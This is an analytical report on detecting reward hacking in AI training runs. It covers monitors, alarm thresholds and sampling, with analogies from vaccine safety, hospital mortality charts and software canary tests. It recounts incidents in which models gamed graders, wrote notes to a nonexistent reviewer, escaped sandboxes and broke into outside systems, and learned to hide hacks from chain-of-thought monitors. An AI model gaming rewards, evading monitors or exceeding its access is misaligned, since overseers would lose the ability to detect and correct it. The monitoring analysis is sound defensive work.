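Restarting runs with a new random seed until one raises no alarm favours runs with hacks that the monitor can't detect. A lab may be tempted to do this because runs with identical settings can turn out differently, so restarting often produces a run without alarms.

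Suppose the lab starts 1,000 runs. In 80 of them, the model develops a hack that the monitor can detect, and these runs raise an alarm 95% of the time. In another 20, the model develops a hack that the monitor can't detect, and these runs raise alarms no more often than good runs do.

| Type of run | Started | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 900 | 855 |
| Recognised hack | 80 | 4 |
| Missed hack | 20 | 19 |

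If the lab replaces every run that raises an alarm until all 1,000 are silent, the final runs will have about the same proportions as the last column. This reduces the share of bad runs from 10% to 2.6%. But the missed hack now accounts for 83% of the bad runs instead of 20%, and the monitor is almost useless for finding the bad runs that remain.

Restarting is much more dangerous if the environment has a serious flaw. Suppose 90% of runs develop the recognised hack, 5% develop the missed one and 5% are good. The lab would need about seven attempts to get a run with no alarm, and that run would have a 66% chance of being bad. Staff should therefore record how many restarts a run needed, because several alarms in a row are evidence that the environment needs repair.

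Baker and colleagues warn that repairing only the flaws a monitor finds might similarly steer models towards hacks it can't find, though they had seen no evidence of this. Wong and colleagues' experiments with discarded rollouts show that this kind of selection can happen within a single run. A separate monitor that plays no part in the decision to restart could check for this, but the losses their judges shared suggest that it may have many of the same blind spots.

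### Measuring the loss with human labels

To find out what a monitor misses, people have to read rollouts it did not flag. The sample should be random and include runs that have never raised an alarm. Reviewers should not know the monitor's verdicts.

If 5% of rollouts hack, about 0.8% of unflagged rollouts are hacks when the monitor's sensitivity is 85%, and 3.7% when it is 30%. In a sample of 300 unflagged rollouts, reviewers should find about two or three hacks in the first case and 11 in the second. If the lab stops trusting the monitor when reviewers find seven or more, it would wrongly distrust a monitor with 85% sensitivity about 1% of the time and would catch a fall to 30% about 93% of the time. At five minutes per rollout and $150 per hour, reviewing the sample would cost $3,750, slightly less than the cost of two training steps in the running example.

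Labelling mistakes can spoil the measurement. If reviewers mistake 1% of honest rollouts for hacks, they will add about three false hacks to the sample, more than the number of real hacks it would contain when the monitor is working well. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent hack.

The sample is much less informative when hacking is rare. If only 1% of rollouts contain hacks, 300 unflagged rollouts would include on average 0.5 hacks at 85% sensitivity and 2.2 at 30%, which are too close to tell apart reliably. The lab could pool samples from runs that share an environment, or test the monitor on known hacks from past runs, although tests on old hacks would not show whether the monitor misses new kinds.

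A small random sample can reveal a large rise in hacking that the monitor misses. In the example where hacking rises from 10% to 32% but the share of rollouts flagged stays the same, 20 random rollouts would contain about six hacks instead of two. A lab could read 20 rollouts from each run every 50 steps. But if it uses the results to decide which runs to restart, it will begin to select for hacks that both the monitor and the reviewers miss.

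## What AI labs have reported about alarms, pauses and rollbacks

In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each described times when they had stopped, reversed or restricted training. Some of their problems arose because staff had dismissed correct alarms from monitors or let the flagged activity continue, and had nothing to do with alarm thresholds.

The next table lists the main halts in training. Only the first was a response to reward hacking in a particular run.

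| Action in 2026 | Reason | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rollback, February | Signs of reward hacking in one run | Staff discarded recent training | Three days of training |
| Anthropic's freeze, April | Faulty environments and accidental training on written reasoning | Changes to training environments | About a month |
| Anthropic's pause, summer | Models had broken into outside systems during tests | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some |
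| OpenAI's pause, summer | A similar incident, and a new model's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used its two-week pause to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. The pause was a management decision, separate from the rule for individual alarms that the company announced in the same post. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety.

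### A three-day rollback

In February, Anthropic rolled back the reinforcement learning run for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had learned the habit in environments whose prompts did mention one. It also kept adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Staff returned to a copy of the model saved before it had learned this behaviour, changed the environments and resumed training.

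If that copy was clean, the behaviour had been developing for at most three days. This is the closest figure to a detection delay in Anthropic's account. In the hypothetical lab, where a step takes half an hour, three days is 144 steps, which would cost $288,000 to repeat.

Notes to a nonexistent reviewer would make an excellent metric because honest rollouts almost never contain them. Suppose they appear in 0.1% of a healthy run's rollouts and the share then rises to 2%. With the usual correlation of 0.3 within tasks, each step provides about 1.9 nats of evidence, five times as much as the monitor's flags do when hacking rises from 1% to 5%. Even with the fleet-wide threshold of 5,000,000, a CUSUM would raise an alarm after about eight steps. But a lab can't start counting these notes until someone notices the first case by reading rollouts. Extra disclaimers are harder to use because honest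 answers contain them too.

### How a backlog turns false alarms into missed hacks

Anthropic began building these monitoring tools with Claude Sonnet 3.7, after detecting that model's tendency to hack only late in training. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment, before and during each run. A person still had to decide what to do about each flagged environment. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than staff could fix them.

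Suppose the automated review flags 30 new environments a week, of which 10 are faulty and 20 are sound. Reviewers can review 20 flags a week, so the backlog grows by 10. After ten weeks, 100 flags are waiting, and a new flag will wait five weeks. A 400-step run lasts just over eight days. If flagged environments stay in use during the wait, a model can finish training on a faulty one about four weeks before anyone reads the flag.

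About 33 of the 100 environments waiting for review are faulty. The automated review caught them all, but the models are still training on them. False alarms take up two-thirds of the reviewers' time, so halving them would let the same reviewers keep pace with new flags.

Reviewers can also clear a backlog by deciding faster, which leads to more mistakes. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer. The company does not say that the backlog caused these mistakes, though time pressure and a long series of false alarms would both make them more likely. If the reviewers in the example got through all 30 flags a week but wrongly dismissed a fifth of the real faults, 20 faulty environments would be in use after ten weeks. Probably nobody would check them again, because the records would list them as safe.

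Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A lab can also have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissals. If 5% of dismissals are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong dismissal.

The April freeze stopped new environments from adding to the problem while staff rebuilt the review process. Over 10% of the environments in production were flagged. Their problems included broken tasks, misconfiguration and reward hacking, and staff fixed each environment before reinstating it. If each environment has a 10% chance of being faulty, a run that uses 40 has a 98.5% chance of including at least one faulty environment, although models cannot exploit every fault.

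Removing a flagged environment until someone clears it also means that a backlog of unreviewed flags temporarily takes some sound environments out of training, rather than letting the lab's models learn from faulty ones.

Frequent flags can lead a lab to leave a monitor off. Anthropic's later assessment covers four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic tested existing safeguards on three of them. The classifiers that protect its public models would have blocked all three, and a classifier from its coding product would have blocked two. Anthropic runs neither safeguard during cybersecurity tests because such tests set off too many flags. The public classifiers flagged the test instructions alone, before the models had done anything. A monitor that works well in ordinary use may therefore need a separate threshold or design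 for tests that ask a model to hack something.

### Warnings that did not stop the activity

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates:

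- On June 27, a security tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to the test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On July 5, a second alert led staff to take a compromised software service offline and rebuild it. Testing resumed on July 7, and the models were back on the internet the next day.
- From July 11 to 13, the models broke into Hugging Face.
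- On July 19, a third alert sounded at 12:03. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the models gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The June 27 alert was correct, and it came only a day after the models had taken control of the software service. A more sensitive monitor would have raised it only slightly sooner. Stopping the test when the alert came might have prevented the break-in two weeks later.

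Part of the problem was that the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know how significant an earlier observation was. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen a model using an unauthorised message board and the internet in late May.

OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common as the run went on, and that some had earned rewards. Unauthorised communication between models remained roughly constant overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A chart of all such communication would not have shown this rise, so a lab should chart the serious cases separately.

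### Pausing unless the flag is false

Under OpenAI's new rule for the most serious alerts, its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. It aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so a pause could come up to an hour after detection. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

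The rule does not cover all reward hacking. A model that overwrites a test file inside its own sandbox is cheating but would not normally violate a critical security boundary.

The earlier costs of $40,000 for a false pause and $50 million for an incident show how strict the rule should be. If a real violation would cause an incident unless staff stopped it, pausing is worthwhile whenever the probability that the flag is real exceeds

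40,000 / (40,000 + 50,000,000) ≈ 0.08%

or about 1 in 1,250. Staff would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the flag was false before letting the activity continue. For ordinary hacking, the earlier cost rule called for a pause only when the probability of hacking reached about 88%.

The rule is practical only if false alerts are extremely rare. The hypothetical fleet produces about 2.5 million rollouts a day, so a monitor with a 5% false positive rate would falsely page staff about 123,000 times a day. Limiting false pages to ten a day would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 250,000 rollouts.

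The next table assumes that staff can clear 80% of false pages within 30 minutes and that pages arrive independently.

| False pages per day | Chance that another page arrives within 30 minutes | False pauses per day | Daily cost of false pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2 | $8,000 |
| 10 | 19% | 2 | $80,000 |
| 50 | 65% | 10 | $400,000 |

Even ten false pauses a day would cost only about 2% of what the lab spends on chips. Staff attention is the tighter limit because, at 50 pages a day, responders would often have to investigate two or more at once. They would then clear fewer in time and pause more healthy runs.

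Ten false pages a day could also lead responders to accept weak explanations for a page after clearing hundreds of false ones. If real violations occurred once a month, only about 1 page in 300 would be real. Pausing after an unresolved page would still be worthwhile, because that is about four times the break-even probability of 1 in 1,250.

The lab therefore has to define "false positive" carefully. If the term includes real events that seem harmless, staff can still make the same mistake under the new rule. On June 27, the responders knew that the network scan was real and where it came from, so they could have called it a false positive only under this broad definition, as normal behaviour for a hacking test. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have put a network scan in its most serious category.

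OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used lessons from that incident to improve how well its monitor detects this kind of behaviour, so catching the same incident is weak evidence that it would catch new ones. The result also does not include a false-alarm rate.

### What staged monitoring costs

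OpenAI's system monitors in stages. Probes check every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored (running the model to produce rollouts, as opposed to updating it), though this varies widely between workloads.

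If half the hypothetical lab's $2,000 per step goes on inference, monitoring at this price costs $200 per step. The earlier cost figures suggest that this is slightly more than good monitoring would save. Without monitoring, hacking that begins partway through a 400-step run continues for about 200 steps on average. Each of those steps costs $2,000 and hacking begins at 1 in 2,000 steps, so the average loss is $200 per step of training. Good monitoring reduces this loss to $28, saving $172 per step.

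If each step of hacking instead has the earlier 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50 million incident, monitoring reduces the average loss from about $5,200 per step to about $510. That saving of almost $4,700 easily justifies spending $200 on monitoring.

The lab could monitor only some of the rollouts for hacking that a rollback can undo. With a correlation of 0.3, four attempts at each of the 16 tasks provide about 72% of the information in all 16 attempts. Monitoring four attempts per task would cut the cost from $200 per step to $50, but would add about ten steps to the delay, which costs about $10 per step of training. Security violations are different because a single unmonitored rollout could cause the harm.

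Monitoring in stages can also make an alarm based on flag counts much faster. Suppose a second monitor checks every flagged rollout, confirms 90% of the hacks and wrongly confirms 5% of the honest rollouts. The two stages together then flag 0.25% of honest rollouts and 76.5% of hacks. A CUSUM on confirmed flags, with an average run length of 5,000 steps, would detect a rise from 1% to 5% hacking in about 7 steps instead of 23. The second monitor would have to read only about 6% of rollouts when hacking is at 1%. But this calculation assumes the two monitors make independent mistakes, and the gain is smaller if the same features mislead both.

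### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic searched in two stages for past cases in which its models had gained access to real outside systems. The first stage checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%). Claude then reviewed each flagged transcript. Anthropic reports that the search found the four incidents it already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity.

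The four incidents involved seven test runs. If each run was one transcript and no others were relevant, the first stage raised the share of relevant transcripts from about 1 in 69 million to 1 in 1.3 million. Its precision was still extremely low, but this did not matter much because a machine read the transcripts it flagged. The second stage had to be far more precise so that people could check its results. The table shows how much reading would remain at different false positive rates if the second stage caught all seven transcripts and a person needed five minutes for each one flagged.

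| Second-stage false positive rate | False flags | Reading time | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 460,000 | 38,000 hours | 1 in 66,000 |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 770 hours | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.001% | 92 | 8 hours | 1 in 14 |

Anthropic does not say how many transcripts its second stage flagged. Five minutes is also an optimistic estimate, since the runs in the known incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours.

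The first stage has to be sensitive, because the second receives only the transcripts that the first flags. If each stage catches 90% of the incidents that reach it, the two together catch only 81%. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but does not prove much, because Anthropic knew what those incidents looked like, and a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

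A monitor can miss an incident because it never receives the relevant transcripts. The company's earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the omitted transcripts later, while gathering material for outside investigators.

A random check of the rejected transcripts would be very unlikely to find such rare events. If the first stage had missed seven more incidents among the 472 million transcripts it rejected, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 in 6,700 chance of including any of them. A lab could instead plant altered copies of known incidents and count how many pass through both stages.

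Both stages can also rely too heavily on a model's written reasoning. Anthropic tested one of its regular monitors on the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when given its written reasoning, which described the environment as simulated, and about 50% when that reasoning was removed. In another incident, the monitor caught the problem only because the model's reasoning acknowledged the harm.

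A lab could therefore run a monitor both with and without the reasoning and chart the two results separately. The extra stream would require higher thresholds, which would add only about two steps of delay.

### Accidental training on written reasoning

Monitors that read a model's reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are useful only if training has not taught the model to hide things there. Labs therefore try to keep the CoT out of the reward calculation, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that they failed to do this in some of their training.

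*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, draws on Anthropic's own reports. An error exposed the model's chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argued that Anthropic should have changed its process after the first discovery. Anthropic added technical safeguards against such errors during the April freeze.

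OpenAI found a similar fault by building an automated scanner and running it on past training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected graders scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no clear effect on the graders' scores, and that an overall measure of how well the reasoning supported monitoring changed little.

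Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small, but pointed out that an average can miss a rare but important effect. Suppose a model mentioned dangerous goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered the reward only in those cases. That would be about 1 in 67,000 of all trajectories. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals without changing either of OpenAI's measures.

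Google reported an accidental penalty that did have a measurable effect, in a small run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use it to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

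If the features rose in proportion to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The next table divides these hacks by whether the model mentioned them.

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 88.8 | 80.1 | Down 10% |
| Hacks the model did not mention | 11.2 | 45.9 | About four times as many |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 | Up 26% |

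A lab that charted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement, and one that charted hacking-related words would have seen a larger one. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in the other run. This compares only two runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

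### When 100 random samples are enough

Redwood suggested that Anthropic would probably have caught the 8% fault by checking 100 random samples of exactly what the reward calculation received. Factories call this kind of check acceptance sampling. An inspector rejects a batch if a random sample from it contains too many defects, though here one defect would be enough.

If a fault affects a share *p* of episodes, the chance that a random sample of *n* episodes includes at least one is

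1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 8% and *n* = 100, this is over 99.9%, so Redwood's claim is sound. At five minutes each, 100 checks would take one person about eight hours and cost $1,250. The method is much less effective for rarer problems.

| Problem | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples include it | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's larger fault | 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
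| OpenAI's fault | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Mythos 5 excusing harmful actions as simulated | 0.025% | 2.5% | About 12,000 |
| Anthropic's earlier fault | 0.01% at most | 1% at most | At least 30,000 |

The third row comes from Anthropic's search for the origins of the behaviour in the Mythos 5 incident. Checking 30,000 samples by hand would cost about $375,000, so very rare faults need a different approach.

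A lab can reduce the number of samples it needs by choosing which part of training to sample. If the earlier fault had affected only episodes in the last 1% of training, it could have affected up to 1% of the episodes there. About 300 samples from that part could then have replaced 30,000 from the whole run. Redwood Research also suggests concentrating some checks on especially influential parts of training, such as the end.

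Coding mistakes often affect every episode in an environment. In that case, a lab with 40 environments could find the mistake by checking one episode from each. A random sample of all episodes might miss an environment that the lab rarely uses.

Software can check far more samples than people can. Redwood proposes changing only the reasoning in a random trajectory and recalculating the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning is probably affecting it. A lab could run this test on every environment before training begins, when people don't yet have a representative sample of episodes to check.

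The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise the fault. If they did so only half the time, 100 samples would still have a 98% chance of revealing the 8% fault. But if nobody had told them that the reward should not depend on the reasoning, they might see the fault in eight samples and report none. Redwood's claim is conditional on reviewers knowing what to look for.

Sampling can also find an error that is present from the first step, which a chart calibrated on the same run would miss.

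### Figures the labs have not published

Anthropic's post about the rollback and OpenAI's post about its pause rule give no alarm thresholds, false-alarm rates per run or measured detection delays. In its technical report, OpenAI promises severity levels for problems during reinforcement learning. The most serious problems would require immediate containment, while staff could deal with others during the run or before the next one. The plan does not attach numbers to these levels.

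Anthropic's assessment of the Mythos 5 incident includes a metric measured during training. A classifier looked for episodes in which the model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. It flagged 3.4% of episodes early in training, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% late. Three averages are too few to show when a change began, and Anthropic gives no false positive rate alongside them.

A lab could report a useful false-alarm rate without revealing how its monitors work. The hypothetical fleet completes about 100,000 steps in ten and a half days. If staff recorded two false pauses in 100,000 healthy steps, the estimated average run length between false pauses would be 50,000 steps, with a plausible range of about 14,000 to 410,000. That range would rule out a rate as high as one false pause every 5,000 steps.

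To measure detection delay, a lab needs to know when the hacking started. It could add a loophole to one environment in a small test run, record when hacking began to rise, and count the steps until the alarm. It could also record how long staff took to act, since in OpenAI's case the tests ran for more than five hours after the July 19 alert.

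## Records from medicine, online services and industry

AI labs have published few false-alarm rates, but public health bodies have monitored many data streams for years and recorded what they found when they investigated alarms. Most vaccine safety alarms were false, usually because of problems that a higher threshold would not have fixed.

### Vaccine safety

The Vaccine Safety Datalink is a US network in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health care organisations use medical records to look for side effects of vaccines. Since 2005 it has run weekly tests for a short list of possible side effects of new vaccines. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years of this work. The network covered 9.2 million people a year and monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each, which made 25 to 35 streams,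 one for each pair of vaccine and outcome.

The network first used Wald's test, which requires users to specify the increase in risk they are testing for. Davis recalls in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (2013) that the same data could lead to opposite conclusions depending on that choice. Suppose doctors record 120 cases of a side effect when 100 are expected. A test for a 20% increase in risk gives a log-likelihood ratio of 1.9, which is evidence of a problem. A test for a doubling gives −16.8, which is strong evidence that the vaccine is safe.

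Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician, solved this with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which estimates the increase from the data. If there are *c* cases when μ are expected, and *c* is larger, the evidence is

*c* ln(*c*/μ) − (*c* − μ)

MaxSPRT chooses the best-fitting increase in risk after seeing the data, which exaggerates the evidence, so its threshold has to allow for this. The threshold limits the chance of any false signal during a surveillance period of fixed maximum length. MaxSPRT has no reset like CUSUM's because a vaccine's side effects are present from the first dose. Hacking can begin partway through a run, at step 300 for example, so a lab would need a version that restarts.

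When very few cases are expected, a single case can look like strong evidence. For example, one case when 0.05 are expected gives a log-likelihood ratio of about 2. Kulldorff and Silva found in *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* that requiring a minimum number of cases before any signal can increase the test's power and shorten the expected time to a signal, at the same overall false-alarm rate. A lab that charts something very rare, such as notes to a nonexistent reviewer, could adopt a similar minimum.

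In three years, the network had ten signals. One led to a change in national vaccination policy, and the other nine were spurious. If each of the 25 to 35 streams had a 5% chance of a false signal, chance would explain only one or two of the nine. Yih and colleagues list other causes: imprecise background rates, changes over time in illness or in how doctors coded it, unsuitable comparison groups, other differences between the groups, and coding errors. They had corrected some of these causes but considered others unavoidable.

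### Bruised toes and other bad baselines

A bad baseline can produce strong evidence of a side effect that doesn't exist. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data* (Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues, 2022) tested common monitoring methods on 93 outcomes that vaccines are not thought to cause, including bruised toes. After 156,467 swine flu vaccinations, the previous year's rate implied 3.4 bruised toes within four weeks, but the records contained 14. The log-likelihood ratio was 9.12, far above the threshold of 1.73.

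The apparent risk disappeared when the researchers compared vaccinated people with themselves at other times. This method, the self-controlled case series, estimated the rate of bruised toes after vaccination at 1.07 times the usual rate, while the historical comparison estimated it at 4.08 times. Most of the methods they tested gave too many false signals.

Negative controls are outcomes that a vaccine cannot cause. Schuemie and colleagues used them to estimate each method's usual error and then corrected its results for that error. This brought the false-alarm rate closer to its target but often made the method miss more real effects. After the correction, self-controlled comparisons found small effects fastest, and historical comparisons did well for large ones.

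A lab could use environments it has thoroughly checked for loopholes as negative controls. If flags rise as much in those environments as elsewhere, the monitor or the style of the model's answers has probably changed. The comparison is imperfect because a model may try to cheat even where cheating cannot succeed.

Historical comparisons remain common despite these problems. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, found them in 78% of 18 recent vaccine studies. They also describe a fivefold increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, among early recipients of the shingles vaccine Shingrix. The increase did not last, and they note that people who get a vaccine first tend to be at higher risk. Early results can also mislead a lab monitoring training runs. If short rollouts finish first, a chart updated before the long ones finish will not represent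 the whole training step.

### Checking a signal before acting on it

The one real signal concerned a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* reports that researchers tracked six outcomes weekly and detected the signal after about 43,000 doses. Children appeared to have twice the usual risk of fever-related seizures 7 to 10 days after vaccination. Further analyses confirmed that the risk was about twice as high as when children received separate measles-mumps-rubella and chickenpox vaccines. The CDC then recommended separate vaccines for most young children's first dose.

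Investigators check whether cases cluster at a plausible time after vaccination, adjust for differences between groups, and read patients' charts to confirm the diagnoses. *Vaccine safety signal detection and evaluation* (Su, 2025) describes the CDC's two stages. The first compares people vaccinated recently with similar people vaccinated some weeks earlier, which is fast but can be biased. The second is a self-controlled analysis, which is less prone to bias but has to wait until the follow-up period ends.

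In January 2023, the first stage produced a signal for strokes among people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced the signal, reported that five other sources, including Medicare records and data from other countries, had not shown the same risk, and recommended no change in vaccination. The FDA (2023) reported that the apparent risk had shrunk by May as more data arrived. Stroke signals returned for two age groups in the 2023–24 season, but self-controlled analyses of both seasons showed no significant increase.

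Vaccination continued during these checks because stopping it would have left people unprotected against a known danger. Training runs rarely have such an urgent benefit, so a lab can pause a run first and check afterwards when the possible harm is serious. It can still do the checks in the same order, with a quick comparison first and then a slower one that has different weaknesses.

The network also tested its methods on a known failure before relying on them. A rotavirus vaccine was withdrawn in 1999, after more than 500,000 infants had received it, because it greatly increased the risk of a bowel obstruction. Researchers replayed the old data week by week and found that their system would have detected the problem. When they did the same with whooping cough vaccines, the newer vaccine wrongly appeared to cause more seizures than the old one, because recorded seizure rates had been rising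 for other reasons. Controlling for that trend reversed the result. A lab can replay past runs, both clean ones and ones known to contain hacking, to find such mistakes before it uses a chart.

### Hospital deaths in England

Researchers at Imperial College London have run CUSUM charts on deaths in English hospitals since 2007. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes charts for 122 diagnoses and procedures at each acute hospital trust, an organisation that runs one or more hospitals. The team checks roughly 16,500 charts each month across about 135 trusts.

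Hospitals treat different kinds of patients, so a statistical model first predicts each patient's risk of death from age, other illnesses, the type of admission and similar facts. An unexpected death then counts for more than an expected one. In a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a patient's death adds 0.67 to the sum if the predicted risk was 2%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%.

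The team set each chart's threshold so that it had a 0.1% probability of triggering by chance alone in a year. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, explain that the designers focused on limiting false alarms because too many would erode confidence in the system. Even so, 135 × 122 charts at 0.1% each would produce about 16 or 17 chance alerts a year. The charts produced 255 alerts in almost three years, so up to 19% may have been due to chance.

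The hypothetical lab could allow each of its 5,000 streams a 0.1% chance of a false alarm during a 400-step run. Under the guarantee for e-detectors, this would require a threshold of 400,000. The fleet would then have at most about one false alarm every 80 steps, close to the rate of false pauses given by the earlier cost rule.

From April 2007 to October 2016, the charts produced 860 alerts. The Imperial team reviewed each one and sent 654 to the hospitals. It withheld the rest mainly because they repeated a recent alert or involved fewer than five expected deaths. The hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission, pursued 154 of a sample of 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The table shows what the hospitals' investigations found.

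| Finding | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with care | 51 | 33% |
| Problems with both care and coding | 55 | 36% |
| Coding problems only | 22 | 14% |
| Unusual mix of patients | 3 | 2% |
| No improvement required | 17 | 11% |
| No review, or no cause stated | 6 | 4% |

The investigations found problems with care in 69% of cases, but the hospitals thought these might have affected patients' outcomes in only 25%. The right measure of success depends on the alert's purpose. An alert that leads to better record-keeping is useful, but it does not confirm that patients died because of poor care.

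One alert helped trigger the investigation of Stafford Hospital, where inquiries found severe failings in emergency care. A system that produces some false alarms can still be valuable if it catches a few very serious problems.

### Investigators who expect to find a problem

Some hospitals probably found faults that had nothing to do with the alert. If 19% of the 154 alerts were due to chance, about 29 investigations should have found no fault behind the alert. Only 20 reported that no improvement was required or that the cause was the mix of patients. This estimate is rough because the regulator did not choose cases at random. Cecil and colleagues also warn of hindsight bias, since reviewers who know about an alert look for problems, and nobody reviewed comparable hospitals without alerts. In an earlier study of a sample of English hospitals, reviewers found avoidable deaths at every one.

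A lab has the same difficulty when it reads rollouts after an alarm. A sample of 20 rollouts has an 18% chance of containing at least one hack if 1% of the run's rollouts hack, and a 64% chance if 5% do. Finding one hack is only modest evidence that hacking has increased. The lab could mix in rollouts from the same run before the alarm and from runs that had no alarm, without telling reviewers which are which.

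Improvement after an alarm can be misleading too. In the three months before an alert, hospitals had 1.9 times the expected number of deaths in the affected group. In the next three months, the ratio fell to 1.3. The alert letters usually arrived about three months after the chart crossed its threshold, so they could not have caused most of this fall. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves. The fall could also reflect regression to the mean, because a chart tends to cross its threshold after a run of bad luck, and the following months are better on average even if nothing else changes.

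If a lab removes an environment after an alarm and the flags fall, that alone does not prove the environment was responsible. The lab can compare the fall with how flags change after false alarms in replays of clean runs. It can also resume a copy of the run with the environment still in place, though this takes more computing time.

Guidance for hospitals is to check the simplest explanations for an alarm first. The Department of Health tells the organisations that run clinical audits to scrutinise their data and analyses within ten working days, before anyone judges the hospital's care. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, which tested CUSUM charts on records of births, gives the same advice. After an alarm, a lab should similarly first check whether the monitor, the logging or the mix of tasks has changed.

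HQIP's *Detection and management of outliers for national clinical audits* (2026) defines an "alert" as a result more than two standard deviations from the target and an "alarm" as one more than three, but warns that with many patients, such a difference may be too small to matter clinically. Across the whole hypothetical fleet, a rise of about 0.7 percentage points in the share flagged at one step would cross a three-standard-deviation limit, even if the cause were harmless.

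### Software releases

Unlike hospital regulators, software companies can choose at random who receives a change. In a canary test, a company gives a new version to a small random group of users and compares them with users of the old version. If errors become more common, it halts the release and restores the old version. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes canary tests at Netflix that check the data continuously and can stop a bad release automatically.

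The comparison group solves much of the problem of drift, because an internet fault that slows playback for everyone affects both versions. The Netflix method can also compare the whole distribution of a metric, so it can detect a change that makes the slowest cases slower without changing the average.

Software companies do not seem to have published a count of false halts comparable to the medical records, so the time lost to blocking good releases has to be estimated. A canary test that checks 20 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would block 64% of good releases. Reducing the chance to 0.25% per metric would lower this to about 5%. If a company made 100 good releases a week and each false halt took three hours of an engineer's time, the change would reduce the time wasted from 192 hours a week to 15, not counting the delay to the releases.

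Engineers may want to repeat a failed test and release the software if it passes the second time. With the stricter test, this would block only 0.25% of good releases. But if a single test catches 80% of bad releases, the two together would catch only 64%, because a bad release needs to pass only one of them. Restarting training runs until no alarm sounds carries the same risk. A longer second test would be safer than a simple repeat.

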